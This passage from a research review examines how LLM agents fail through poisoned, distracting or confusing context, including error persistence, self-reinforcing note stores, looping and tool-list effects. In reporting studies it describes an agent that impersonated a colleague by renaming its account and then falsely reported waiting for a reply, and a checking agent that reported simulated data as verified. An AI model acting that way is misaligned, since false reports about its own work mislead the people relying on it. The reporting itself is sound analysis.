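But the experiment differs greatly from poisoning in Breunig's sense. A false belief guides what an agent does next. The belief about the tea gave the Pokémon agent somewhere to go and something to look for, whereas a wrong total of 27 doesn't change which word the user will name. The errors in the artificial histories were also numerous and unrelated, while poisoning can begin with a single claim, like the premature answers that models hold on to in conversation. Turn accuracy also excludes inherited errors by design, although Breunig's definition is about those errors. The experiment is strong evidence that a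 record full of mistakes leads to more mistakes, but it provides little evidence about how long one false statement persists.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) directly tested whether errors persist in context, in an experiment run in October 2026. At each of 400 steps, Qwen3 8B, with thinking turned off, received a record containing a code, two numbers and a random string. It had to reply with a count of the records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string, and to flag any code it had seen before. Its own replies stayed in the context. Without intervention, it never miscounted in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps.

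Shortly after step 100, Serval changed one number in the model's own reply, raising the count by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false count and was still off by 10 when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. In another 20 runs with the same records, Serval put a line with the true count before every later message, and the model returned to the true count within two steps every time.

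This matches Breunig's definition better than the running sum does, because a single false value entered the record and the model used it repeatedly. The mistake reflects less badly on the model than it seems to, though, because the task required the model to carry its previous count forward, and it could have noticed the error only by recounting more than 100 records. The experiment shows that a model will continue from a false value when nothing nearby contradicts it.

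A related test gives a reason to doubt that one kind of error in the record always makes other kinds more likely. Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each message, and the count went wrong in all 20 runs. On one of the two machines, 63% of all lines had a wrong count. Yet the error rate on codes and sums was 0.58%, against 0.77% without the block, a difference well within chance. The wrong counts may not have been recognizable as errors, however, because a count that is off by 10 still goes up by one each time.

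Serval also tested whether the true count helps when the disturbance continues. Each row of the table covers 20 runs of 200 steps.

| What came before each message | Runs with a wrong count | Lines with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (earlier runs, cut to 200 steps) | 0 | 0% |
| Irrelevant block | 15 | 37% |
| Irrelevant block and a neutral line as long as the reminder | 19 | 43% |
| Irrelevant block, with the true count once, after the first error | 15 | 21% |
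| Irrelevant block and the true count | 0 | 0% |

The neutral line was as long as the reminder but didn't help, so the reminder's length can't explain the improvement. A single reminder was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never got back to the true count, one recovered for fewer than five steps, four recovered and relapsed, four recovered for good, and one ended too soon to tell. Correcting an error once may therefore not be enough while the old wrong lines remain in the context, though the irrelevant text that caused the errors was still arriving and may also have contributed. These results come from one small model with a trivial counter, and the experimenter supplied the true count, which a working agent would have to get some other way.

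### When an agent reads its own notes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied errors in a store of notes that an agent both writes and searches. They invented a company, Baldrix Holdings, and a figure of 68.91 million. The store began with ten records about the figure, nine of which had one digit wrong. At every step a program picked eight records at random, the model answered a plain question from them, and the program added the answer to the store. The program never deleted anything, so after 150 steps the store held 160 records.

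Five models did three runs each. In eight of the 15 runs, the store largely recovered and ended with at most 31% false records. In the other seven, most records were false at the end, and in six of those the share was above 93%. The average across all runs was about 50%, but only one run ended near that figure. Results were much worse in a larger set of 220 runs, where 173 ended with mostly false records and 39 recovered.

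To explain the split, Chen and colleagues measured how often each model repeats the false figure when a given number of the eight records contain it. They then replaced each model with a random process that repeated the figure at the same rates. For every model, the simulated success rate was within one run of the real one. When the process instead gave the false answer at a fixed rate, regardless of what it retrieved, many runs ended between the two extremes. So the split depends on feedback, in which more false records lead to more false answers, which become new records. This is the clearest demonstration that errors can sustain themselves without an attacker.

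Knowledge from training gives some protection against false records. Chen and colleagues ran a version of their experiment with 36 real facts. When every retrieved record was false, the models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the least familiar third of the facts and 41% of the time for the most familiar third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, still ended with a mostly false store in all 20 runs.

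The timing of corrections also mattered. In some runs, Chen and colleagues had the program write a true record at a fixed number of steps. When these corrections came at the start, 20% of runs ended with a mostly false store, compared with 33% when they were spread evenly, 40% when they came at the end, and 47% when there were none. A rule that admitted only answers agreeing with the majority of the store backfired because the majority was false. Under this rule, every model ended with a store that was 99.3% false.

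Starting with nine false records out of ten is extreme, and real agents don't usually search their notes at random. When Chen and colleagues ranked records by similarity to the question instead, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell by 50 points when one record in ten was false at the start, and rose by about 7 points when nine in ten were. How often stores end up mostly false therefore depends heavily on the search method, and these numbers can't be used to estimate how often it happens in practice.

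### Tracing errors through agent runs

Studies of real runs are more realistic than experiments but less controlled. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated failures from three agent benchmarks for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They judged that something similar to self-conditioning was present in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). But repetition alone doesn't show that the earlier mistake caused the later one, because an agent that doesn't know how to use a website will make the same mistake twice whether or not it can see the first attempt.

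*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. In four of them, a model turned error logs, old alerts or similar leftover text in its context into a confident false report. In one case, a logging bug saved an error page in place of the day's news signals. The model then wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models), and the assistant sent it to the user as a routine digest. The original error came from the harness, not from a hallucination. The case shows how easily a model can build on bad input, but a single false report covers only half of Breunig's definition. Wu also selected incidents that had gone unnoticed for a while.

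*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells a run that comes closer to the full definition. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

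To find out how common such chains are, Wang and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. For each run, Claude recorded where the error entered, whether later steps reused it, and whether anything in the run contradicted it. In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept the erroneous information and reused it. In the 88 runs from the Who&When collection, the median distance from the error's origin to its symptom was 5.5 steps, the mean was 17.9, and the maximum was 126.

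Wang and colleagues defined the symptom as the step where the agent gives its failing answer or the run ends, even if signs of trouble appeared earlier. The median of 5.5 steps therefore measures how long before that step the errors entered, not how long they stayed hidden. It also combines runs from two quite different systems. The median was 18 steps in the longer runs, which came from a system called Magentic-One, and 5 in the shorter ones.

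In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run ended. The agents acted on it in seven. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms in question as verified. Altogether, the evidence went unused in 88% of the 68 runs. When a problem was flagged, the agents usually planned again. The new plan changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, and none of the responses fully removed the error.

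The 88% comes from a sample in which every run had failed. An agent that notices contradicting evidence and recovers will often succeed, which keeps its run out of such a sample, so the share of all errors that agents overlook could be much lower. Wang and colleagues also did not have humans check Claude's annotations, although in 59% of the Who&When runs the origin Claude identified was within one step of the mistake that human annotators had marked as decisive. In addition, 55% of the Magentic-One runs in the sample ended with an answer that the harness had produced after a crash, so those agents lost their chance to recover.

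Deep-research agents, which search the web and write reports, reuse their errors much less often. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on 100 tasks chosen or altered to provoke hallucinations. About 10% to 15% of the agents' claims were fabricated, but in the five systems whose plans were visible, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions built on an earlier hallucinated claim. Most fabrications apparently did not affect later planning, though this measure would miss a false claim that an agent copied straight into its final report.

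The low rate is also per action, while Wang and colleagues counted whole runs. At Gemini's rate of 1.1%, runs of 50 planned actions would average about one affected action for every two runs, and one is enough to send a search in the wrong direction. The two studies' findings on timing are closer. Wang and colleagues found that errors typically entered about a fifth of the way through a run. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents that Zhan and colleagues tested, more than 57% of the errors that later errors depended on came in the first third.

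## Context distraction: repeating history instead of planning afresh

An agent can get stuck even when everything in its context is true. Suppose a coding agent makes a small edit, runs the tests, sees the same failure and tries another small edit, repeating this cycle forty times. Its context now contains an accurate record of forty similar attempts. Breunig calls this kind of failure context distraction. His definition combines three claims: the agent repeats its past actions, it does so more as the context grows, and it does so because it neglects what it learned in training. Experiments support these claims to very different degrees.

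### The remark about 100,000 tokens

Google reported anecdotally that its Pokémon agent favored repeating old actions over making new plans once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. Google gave no count of repeated actions and no comparison with shorter contexts. Just before that remark, it credited much of the agent's success to Gemini's ability to reason over a context of 100,000 tokens. A stuck agent also accumulates context, so repetition could coincide with long contexts even if length did not cause it.

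Breunig wrote that the agent repeated itself "instead of using its training to develop new strategies". Google had contrasted repetition with new planning but didn't mention training. Breunig also wrote that smaller models have a much lower "distraction ceiling", citing the Databricks study of retrieved documents. Neither Google nor Databricks measured a fixed length at which a given model starts repeating actions, though the word "ceiling" suggests there is one that a developer could look up and stay below.

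### Conversational inertia

Language models are good at picking up a task from examples in the prompt, which is called few-shot learning. If a prompt contains three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model will translate the fourth. A person chooses these examples, and they are normally correct. An agent's context is also a series of situations, each followed by a response, but the model wrote the responses itself and some may be poor. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that models imitate these responses as though they were good examples, a tendency they call conversational inertia.

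Their evidence for the mechanism comes from attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. When they plotted these weights, they saw diagonal stripes. The tenth token of a new response gave unusually high weight to tokens around the tenth position of each earlier response, and so on down the line. To put a number on this, they took the weights from the model's last layer and averaged them over its attention heads, which compute attention in parallel. For a response of *n* tokens, their description amounts to

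D = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ Σⱼ w(i, k, j), counting only positions with |j − i| ≤ 5,

where w(i, k, j) is the weight that token *i* of the new response gives to token *j* of earlier response *k*. Diagonal attention averaged 0.0205 for Qwen3-8B and 0.0154 for Llama 3.1 8B. That is about 2% of all attention, and a little over a fifth of the attention that goes to earlier responses.

As the number of rounds rose, the share of the model's attention on earlier responses grew and the share on the system prompt shrank. Some of that growth came from adding up attention over more responses. But the user messages, which carry the environment's feedback, also increased in number, and their share stayed roughly level.

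A diagonal stripe isn't necessarily harmful. Agents usually write every response in the same format, and a model may attend to earlier responses only to reproduce that format. The proposed mechanism is plausible because other researchers have found attention heads, called induction heads, that locate an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it. But Wan and colleagues say they haven't established that diagonal attention causes poor performance.

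### Full history against shorter histories

They then tested four ways of handling the history. Full history keeps every round, where a round is one observation and one response. A window keeps only the latest six rounds. Clipping lets the history grow until it would reach twelve rounds, then cuts it back to the latest round. Summarizing cuts the history at the same points, but the model first writes a summary of it, which stays in the context.

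The eight environments were a maze, simulated household chores (ALFWorld), a simulated online shop (WebShop), a crafting game (TextCraft), a grid with holes to avoid, Hangman, the number puzzle 2048 and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour. Scores run from 0 to 100, and some environments give partial credit.

| Model | History | Maze | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
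| Qwen3-8B | Full | 39.0 | 61.0 | 23.3 | 67.5 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Window | 74.0 | 68.2 | 40.0 | 71.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Summarized | 78.0 | 71.0 | 46.5 | 80.5 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Clipped | 83.0 | 67.7 | 44.4 | 82.3 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full | 48.0 | 20.3 | 29.1 | 49.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Window | 79.7 | 21.5 | 45.4 | 68.2 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Summarized | 81.5 | 31.5 | 37.6 | 62.7 | 57.9 |
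| Llama 3.1 8B | Clipped | 82.5 | 28.5 | 43.6 | 70.0 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full | 62.0 | 62.0 | 45.5 | 52.0 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Window | 82.0 | 52.5 | 37.8 | 55.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Summarized | 71.0 | 56.2 | 42.2 | 66.7 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Clipped | 81.0 | 54.5 | 39.8 | 81.8 | 71.1 |

Clipping beat full history by 14.5 points for Qwen, 10.9 for Llama and 6.5 for GPT-4o-mini. The maze accounts for 5.5 of Qwen's 14.5 points. Each new observation in the maze gives the agent's position, the goal and the adjacent walls, so old rounds add fairly little. In the household and the shop, an agent benefits from remembering where it has looked, and GPT-4o-mini did best in both with its full history. For that model, the benefit of the information in the history evidently outweighed any inertia in these two environments. Qwen and Llama, the two smaller open models, did worst with full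 history in all four environments shown.

Clipping also beat the sliding window, by 4.0 points for Qwen, 0.6 for Llama and 5.1 for GPT-4o-mini. A clipped history varies from one to eleven rounds but averages six, the same as the window, so average length can't explain the difference. Wan and colleagues think the regular cut breaks up patterns that a sliding window always carries forward. For Qwen and Llama, adding summaries to clipping didn't improve results on average, so much of the benefit of summarizing probably comes from deleting old rounds.

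The "full" history was sometimes incomplete. An appendix gives caps of 20 rounds for 2048 and the grid, 35 for WebShop and 50 for ALFWorld, where a run could last 120 rounds. The rounds were also short text exchanges, so the contexts were almost certainly far below 100,000 tokens. If inertia caused the losses, it did so within a few dozen rounds and doesn't require a very long context. These results don't show what happens near the size that Google mentioned.

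Clipping removes the agent's own responses but also shortens the context, so we can't use the table to separate the effect of inertia from the general harm of a long context. Wan and colleagues also ran Qwen with StreamingLLM, which keeps the first four tokens of the context and a sliding window of recent ones, here with a limit of 2,048 tokens. It scored 54.6, practically the same as with full history. Shortening the context this way brought no gain, but StreamingLLM also cuts off rounds partway through and can lose most of the instructions, which may have cancelled out any benefit of the shorter context.

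### Testing whether imitation is the cause

A small experiment in the maze comes closer to controlling for length. Wan and colleagues placed the agent at a fixed position and gave it one of two invented histories, each four moves long. The good history (left, left, up, up) led straight to the current position, while the bad one went back and forth (right, left, right, left). They ran 64 episodes of up to 60 steps.

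Agents did much worse after the bad history. They scored 3.1 with a window and 32.8 with clipping. A six-round window soon drops the four invented moves, but by then the agent has added similar moves of its own, which keep the pattern going. Since the starting point and the number of moves were the same, this is good evidence that the content of an agent's history affects what it does next. But the evidence comes from only one kind of maze, and four moves is a short context.

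The researchers also tried to train the tendency away, with a method they call Context Preference Learning. At each step of a run, the model proposes one action from its long history and another from only the last six rounds. The program carries out the long-history action, so both histories follow the supposedly worse path. It keeps a pair only if the run has gone on long enough for the two histories to differ by at least 20 steps and the two actions differ. Training then makes the short-history action more likely than the long-history one, given the short history *C* as input. The loss to minimize is

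L = −log σ(β [log(π(aₛ|C) / π₀(aₛ|C)) − log(π(aₗ|C) / π₀(aₗ|C))]),

where aₛ and aₗ are the short-history and long-history actions, π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, σ is the logistic function and β is 0.01. This is direct preference optimization, a standard way of training on pairs. The loss is low when training has raised the odds of aₛ relative to aₗ. The method needs no scores from the environment and changes only 0.4% of the model's parameters. The researchers collected 1,000 pairs in each environment.

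Training cut Qwen's diagonal attention by about 11% and raised its average score under all four ways of handling history, for instance from 68.9 to 72.5 with clipping. This fits the idea that inertia does harm, but two results weaken the case. First, training barely changed Llama's scores, which rose 0.6 points with clipping and fell 0.4 with full history. The researchers attribute this to Llama's weaker inertia, yet Llama lost nearly as much from full history as Qwen did. Second, the trained Qwen still scored only 59.0 with full history, 13.5 points below its clipped score. If inertia explained most of the original 14.5-point gap, training against it should have closed more of the gap, although the training used only short histories as input and may have carried over poorly to long ones. The pairs also capture any other effect that a long history has on an action, not only imitation.

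### Agents also repeat themselves when history is missing

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *DeLoop* that shortening the history can make repetition worse. They count a loop whenever an agent repeats a tool call with the same arguments and gets exactly the same result. Their main test, CodeGym, turns coding problems into tasks that an agent solves through a series of tool calls. In one task, an agent counting clusters of servers searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same server each time because it had never marked that server as visited.

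With its full history, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs. When the harness summarized the history each time it passed 4,096 tokens, the rate rose to 57.3%, and with a 2,048-token limit, to 64.7%. The success rate fell from 31.7% with full history to 25.1% with the 4,096-token limit.

To find out why, Chen, Singh and colleagues rebuilt 300 histories and deleted the record of the agent's most recent call from one copy of each. The model repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record intact and 48.8% of the time without it. A separate test used 150 points where the agent had actually looped, and kept every version of the history the same length. There, the model repeated the call 15.3% of the time with the record and 43.3% without it. A one-line statement of the action and its result worked nearly as well as the full record, at 17.6%. Having an action in its history therefore made the model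 much less likely to take that exact action again, whereas simple copying would have made it more likely.

Even with the full record in context, the agent looped in 29.0% of runs. Adding a ledger of past actions to the summary didn't help, and 62.7% of those runs looped.

They also tried a form of clipping that cut the history from twelve rounds to six. Compared with full history, loops rose from 29.0% to 37.0% and success fell from 31.7% to 28.3%. The drop in success is about ten tasks out of 300, well within chance, but Wan and colleagues found a large gain with the same model. Wan and colleagues got their best results by cutting to one round, though their twelve-to-six version still averaged 62.1, well above full history. The difference in tasks probably explains more of the disagreement than the number of rounds kept. A CodeGym agent often has to remember what a call returned, while a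 maze agent can mostly work from what it currently sees.

An agent may therefore repeat itself because it follows a pattern in its history or because it no longer has the record of what it tried. Shortening the history helps in the first case but hurts in the second. Breunig's definition covers only the first, but the two look alike in a log, so a developer who sees an agent looping late in a long run can't assume that the context is too long. The last summary may have left out something the agent needed. Neither cause clearly explains the behavior of Llama 3.1 8B, which looped in about 44% of CodeGym runs with or without summaries.

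### When repetition is useful

Repeating an action is often correct. In a maze, for example, the shortest path may require moving right five times in a row. Qwen3-8B repeated its last action 22% of the time in Wan and colleagues' maze, but that rate alone doesn't show how many of the repeats were mistakes.

Harmful imitation differs from learning in that the agent continues its past behavior whether or not it worked, instead of dropping what failed. The good and bad maze histories test for this, and the agents kept following the bad one even though they were making no progress.

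The CodeGym agent did more than imitate. Chen, Singh and colleagues looked at 80 points where an earlier call had returned something different, so that repeating it was reasonable. At these points, the record lowered the rate of repeating the call from 64.8% to 51.7%, compared with a drop from 53.3% to 16.5% at looping points in the same experiment. The model evidently used the results to some extent. With full history, close but not exact repeats of earlier calls were more common in the tasks that the agent solved.

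*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which users supplied a problem in parts or corrected earlier statements. The researchers had GPT-4o rate how closely each final answer followed the reasoning of the one before it. The ratings were about equally high whether the final answer was right or wrong, and the researchers conclude that models keep following earlier reasoning regardless of its quality. GPT-4o also traced 70% to 90% of the errors to earlier responses.

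Two features of the analysis make these results less decisive. The researchers sorted the histories by whether the final answer was correct, so the "good" group includes conversations in which a model noticed a bad start and recovered. The error count also covers only problems that the model usually solved when it got all the information at once, so the conversation itself was already a likely cause of the errors. Still, the conversations had only a handful of turns, so they add to the evidence that models can follow their own earlier output too closely even in a short context.

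Learning from context may also get harder as the context grows. On *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn and apply new material from their context, most models solved about 25% to 35% of tasks with up to 4,000 tokens of context and 5% to 10% with more than 32,000. The longer contexts also contain more to learn, so length is only part of the explanation. But if models over-focus on long contexts, that doesn't appear to help them learn from the material.

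### Larger models and longer runs

The models in Wan and colleagues' main experiment are small by 2026 standards, and Qwen ran with thinking turned off. This matters because thinking protected models from self-conditioning in the running-sum experiment. The researchers also tested a larger agent on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions. Clipping the history from twelve rounds to six scored 29.3%, while a nine-round window of the same average length scored 23.4%. They didn't test the agent with its full history, so the result is weak evidence about the harm of a long history.

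Recent large models do loop. Chen, Singh and colleagues ran three Gemini 3 models with and without summaries, and all three looped even with full history. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped least, but its rate rose 2.9 times with summaries. That increase may be too high, because the summary figure covers only runs long enough to trigger a summary, and longer runs offer more chances to loop. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's success rate across all tasks was 57.0% with full history and between 46.0% and 56.0% under five ways of compressing it. The harness summarized these models' histories at just 1,400 tokens, so the experiment tested the effect of losing a short history rather than carrying a very long one.

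In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested larger models over longer runs. Their agents, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 235B, had to discover hidden rules by experiment, such as how an alien organism inherits its traits. In the heaviest setting, runs averaged more than 200,000 tokens and 400 tool calls. The researchers identified "in-context locking", in which an agent gets stuck in the patterns it started with, as one of the two main causes of failure. The entropy of the models' output, which measures how unpredictable each next token is, also fell over the course of a run, then rose slightly near the end.

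Repetition would lower entropy, but so would successful learning, since an agent that has worked out the rules has less reason to hesitate. Luo and colleagues tested whether longer tasks lowered scores by adding more hidden rules, which gives the agent more to discover as well as a longer context. Their harness also discarded the oldest messages after 200, so some agents may have forgotten their early experiments.

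Coding agents show a pattern that fits distraction better. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a study that compared one long session with independent fresh attempts, in sessions of up to 100 million tokens. The long session improved faster at first, presumably because the agent could build on its earlier work, but it later fell behind, and several shorter sessions could beat one long session on the same budget. This is roughly what we would expect if the agent stuck to its early approach. But the comparison doesn't show whether the cause was imitation, length or an early design choice that was hard to undo.

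Long inputs may also reduce planning without any imitation. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), adding a long input to mathematics problems cut Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning by 53%, from 8,003 tokens to 3,762. With thinking turned off, the long input shortened its answers by only 19%. An agent that thinks half as long will probably come up with fewer new plans and fall back on familiar actions as a result. If so, clipping would help by restoring the reasoning, and imitation of old responses wouldn't be needed to explain the benefit.

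### Does the agent neglect its training?

If Breunig's explanation is right, a model should draw less on what it learned in training as its context grows. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Unseen*, tested something close to this and found the reverse. They used Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, choosing for each model 300 questions about people and other entities that it consistently answered the same way from memory. They then gave the model a passage supporting either that answer or a different one, surrounded by irrelevant text, up to about 30,000 tokens for Mistral and 120,000 for Llama.

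When the passage contradicted a model's own answer, both models usually gave the passage's answer. But as the irrelevant text grew, they gave their own answer more often, especially Llama. Accuracy was also higher when the passage agreed with the model's own answer, and for Llama the gap grew to as much as 10 points when the text was long.

The model may have fallen back on its training because it failed to find the passage, rather than because a long context made it trust its training more. Either way, knowledge from training had more influence in a long context, whereas Breunig's definition implies that it should have less.

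Another experiment by Fu and colleagues gives his account some support. They applied STRING, a technique that improves retrieval over long inputs by making a model treat distant tokens as if they were nearer. The models got better at questions whose answer was in the context and worse at those they could answer only from memory. Given entirely irrelevant text, they more often took a wrong answer from it. So a model that is better at using long contexts could be less likely to use its own knowledge, which is a concern now that retrieval has improved so much.

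It isn't inevitable, though. Fu and colleagues also wrote questions that need both memory and retrieval, such as what the writer of *The Stranger* likes best. The model has to recall that Albert Camus wrote the book and then find an invented sentence about Camus in a long text. With three decoy sentences about other people, Qwen2.5 72B scored 98.9% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 74.7% when both could give longer answers.

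Training can also make a model depend on context. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, each with eight documents attached. They varied how many of the eight came from the subject of the exam. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when helpful documents were present at test time, and worse when documents were missing or misleading. Since the number of documents was fixed, the difference came from their relevance. The researchers attribute it to a model having less need to store what it can look up. Such a model would lean on its context in short prompts as well as long ones, because it learned less during training. This differs from Breunig's claim, which is about a model that stops using knowledge it has.

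In agents, the more obvious failure is sometimes the opposite one, relying on training instead of the accumulated context. *AgentLongBench* (2026) reports that leading models often guessed from their training when a task's wording offered clues, and struggled to track changes over many steps. The Pokémon agent also relied on its training when it searched for the tea, deep into a very long run.

These tests are about facts, but Breunig was writing about strategies. A model might remember who wrote *The Stranger* in a context of any length and still fail to use its general skill at getting out of a dead end. The action pairs that Wan and colleagues collected come closest to testing this. In the same state, Qwen often chose one action when given its long history and another when given only the last six rounds, and training on the second kind of action improved its play. The model was able to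 choose the better action, but something about the long history kept it from doing so. Breunig's explanation is most likely to hold in cases like these.

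## Context confusion from too many tools

An agent's context can contain a lot of superfluous text before the agent takes its first step, because many harnesses load the definition of every available tool and most jobs need only a few. Unneeded tools were Breunig's main example of context confusion, in which a model uses superfluous content and gives a worse response.

A long list of tools might hurt an agent's performance because of its length, or because some of the tools are hard to tell apart. If length is the cause, removing any unneeded tool should help. If similarity is the cause, a hundred distinct tools may be harmless while two near-duplicates create problems.

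### From a list of definitions to a tool call

*ComplexMCP* (2026), a test of agents with large sets of tools, uses the standard setup, in which the prompt explains how to write a tool call and then lists every tool with its description. The model chooses a tool by generating its name like any other text, so every definition in the prompt can affect the choice.

*ToolChoiceConfusion* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) gives the example of a request to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 p.m. The agent has to search the calendar first, because it can't update an event without the event's ID. Tools for creating and deleting events are related to the request but don't help. The agent might create a second appointment, or call the update tool before searching, with an ID it made up. It might also choose the right tool but enter the wrong time, or not use a tool at all. Studies differ in whether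 they score only the choice of tool or the finished task.

Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to other software. A single MCP server can supply dozens of tools. Atlassian's *MCP Compression*, a company blog post, reports that the definitions for a GitHub-style server with 94 tools take up 17,600 tokens, or about 187 tokens per tool. Adding tools therefore lengthens the prompt as well as giving the model more tools to choose from. Atlassian can compress these definitions to 500 tokens and let the model look up the details when it needs them. Most studies change the number of tools and the prompt length together, but an experimenter could use this kind of compression to change only the length.

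### The 46 tools and the "44%" gain

Breunig's most striking example comes from *Less is More* (Paramanayakam, Karatzas and colleagues, 2024), which studied small models on a low-power computer. In one test, a quantized version of Llama 3.1 8B, which stores each parameter with less precision to save memory, was given a single request from GeoEngine, a benchmark of mapping and satellite-image tasks. The model chose the wrong tool when the prompt included all 46 of the benchmark's tools, but succeeded when it included only 19.

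That is a single query, which the researchers presented as an illustration. They also report that the same quantized model succeeded on 57% of GeoEngine queries, apparently with the benchmark's usual 46 tools, so a list of that length didn't generally make the model fail.

The main experiment used 230 queries from GeoEngine and another 230 from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, with 51 functions. The model first described the ideal tools for each query without seeing the available ones. A search program then gave it a short list of the available tools closest to those descriptions. If the matches were poor or the call failed, the model received the full set.

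This brought Llama's success rate on the Berkeley questions to 44.2%, which Breunig misreported as an improvement "by 44%". Paramanayakam and colleagues don't give the starting rate beside that figure, but their scores for four quantized versions of Llama on this benchmark range from 20.4% to 44.4%, so the gain could be anything from nothing to 24 points. Llama scored 63.0% without quantization, so compressing the model seems to have hurt its performance more than the long list of tools did.

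With the short list, Llama chose the right tool 93.8% of the time but succeeded on only 44.2% of queries. Most of its failures must have come from using the right tool incorrectly, for example by giving it the wrong type of input. Among the other models, Qwen2-7B reached 68% on the Berkeley questions, "remarkably better" than before. Mistral's success rate didn't improve, but it finished in 77% less time.

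The comparison also changed several things at once. Cutting the tool list shortened the prompt, and the model had an extra step for reasoning about what the request required. Either could have helped. Lack of context space probably wasn't the problem, because giving the unfiltered models a larger context window made no significant difference.

### What the Berkeley leaderboard compares

Breunig cited the leaderboard's columns based on real function definitions contributed by companies as evidence that models do worse with more than one tool. But the leaderboard uses different questions for its one-function and several-function categories. The basic one-function category has 400 entries of its own, according to *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026). Harder questions could therefore explain the lower scores.

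His other observation is better evidence. Every model sometimes called a function when none of the supplied ones was relevant and it should have made no call. It couldn't have done so with no functions in the prompt, so the superfluous definition did contribute to the mistake. This fits Breunig's definition closely, but it can happen with a single unneeded tool, so it doesn't show the effect of having too many.

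### Thresholds of 30 and 100 tools

Breunig wrote in a follow-up post that choosing the right tools became critical for DeepSeek-V3 above 30 tools, and that above 100 the model was "virtually guaranteed" to fail. He credited both thresholds to *RAG-MCP* (Gan and Sun, 2025), which tested a search step that picks relevant tools before the model sees any tool definitions.

The stress test in *RAG-MCP* ranged from 1 to 11,100 tools, according to a summary on besthub.dev. With the search step, the model chose the right tool 43.13% of the time, compared with 18.20% and 13.62% for two simpler methods. Breunig's "3x better" compares the highest and lowest of these figures. Even the best method was wrong more often than right, and the thresholds describe only one model, tested mainly on a web search task.

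Other models do much better with 100 tools. In *HumanMCP*, Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues (2026) used language models to write requests for about 2,800 real MCP tools, imitating users who ranged from novices describing a problem to experts naming the tool they wanted. They tested three small models on a fixed set of 500 requests. Each prompt contained the correct tool and a random selection of others. The table shows how often each model chose the correct tool.

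| Model | 10 tools | 50 tools | 100 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2% | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97.8% | 91.9% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.4% | 93.6% | 88.2% |

This comparison is much fairer than the leaderboard's because the requests stayed the same, and the ten-point losses are too large to be chance. But the results show no sudden failure at 30 or 100 tools. Gemini still scored 87.4% with 500 tools, almost the same as with 100. Its score then fell to 65% with 2,000, dropping most sharply after 1,000. At Atlassian's 187 tokens per tool, 2,000 definitions would take up about 374,000 tokens, so prompt length may explain part of that drop.

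A random selection also gets harder in another way as it grows. Suppose the correct tool has five close matches in a collection of 2,800. The chance that *n* randomly chosen extra tools include at least one of them is roughly

1 − (1 − *n*/2,800)⁵.

That gives 1.6% for nine extra tools, about 16% for 99 and more than 99% for 1,999. Accuracy would fall as the number of tools grew even if only the close matches caused errors. The scoring may also exaggerate the drop, since it counts only one tool as correct for each request, and a larger selection is more likely to include another that would have worked.

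### Similar tools in a short list

Experiments can avoid much of this problem by keeping the tool list the same length and changing only which tools are on it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mem2ActBench*, a benchmark of 400 requests in which the agent must find missing details in old conversations. They gave Qwen2.5 models the correct tool alone, then with one or four others, which were either random or the most similar ones in the library.

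| Extra tools | Measure | 1 tool | 2 tools | 5 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Correct tool chosen | 94.50% | 95.50% | 93.50% |
| Similar | Correct tool chosen | 94.50% | 78.00% | 69.75% |
| Random | Tool and all arguments correct | 18.25% | 18.00% | 17.00% |
| Similar | Tool and all arguments correct | 18.25% | 16.50% | 14.25% |

Adding four random tools barely changed the score, but adding a single similar one lowered it by 16.5 points. With five tools in each list, the score was nearly 24 points lower when the tools were similar than when they were random. The lists were probably of similar length too, so this is the clearest evidence that similarity does harm by itself. It also shows that confusion doesn't require a long context.

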